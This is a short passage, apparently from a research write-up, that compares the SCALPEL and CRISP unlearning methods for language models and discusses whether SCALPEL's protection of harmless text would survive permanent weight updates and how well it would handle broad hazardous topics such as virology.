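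SCALPEL still works through a hook, and Zehavi and colleagues name permanent weight updates as the next step. CRISP's loss could use SCALPEL features, since it needs only an encoder and a list of features to suppress. The protection for harmless text would not necessarily carry over. SCALPEL's proven limit on the average change to background activations depends on subtracting each feature only in proportion to its activity, which fine-tuned weights may not do.

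The benefit may also be smaller for hazardous knowledge than for fictional authors. By the energy argument, SCALPEL should help most with narrow targets that contribute little to the activations. Virology is a broad subject, and SCALPEL could learn to separate its dangerous parts from the rest only if the retain texts included plenty of harmless virology.
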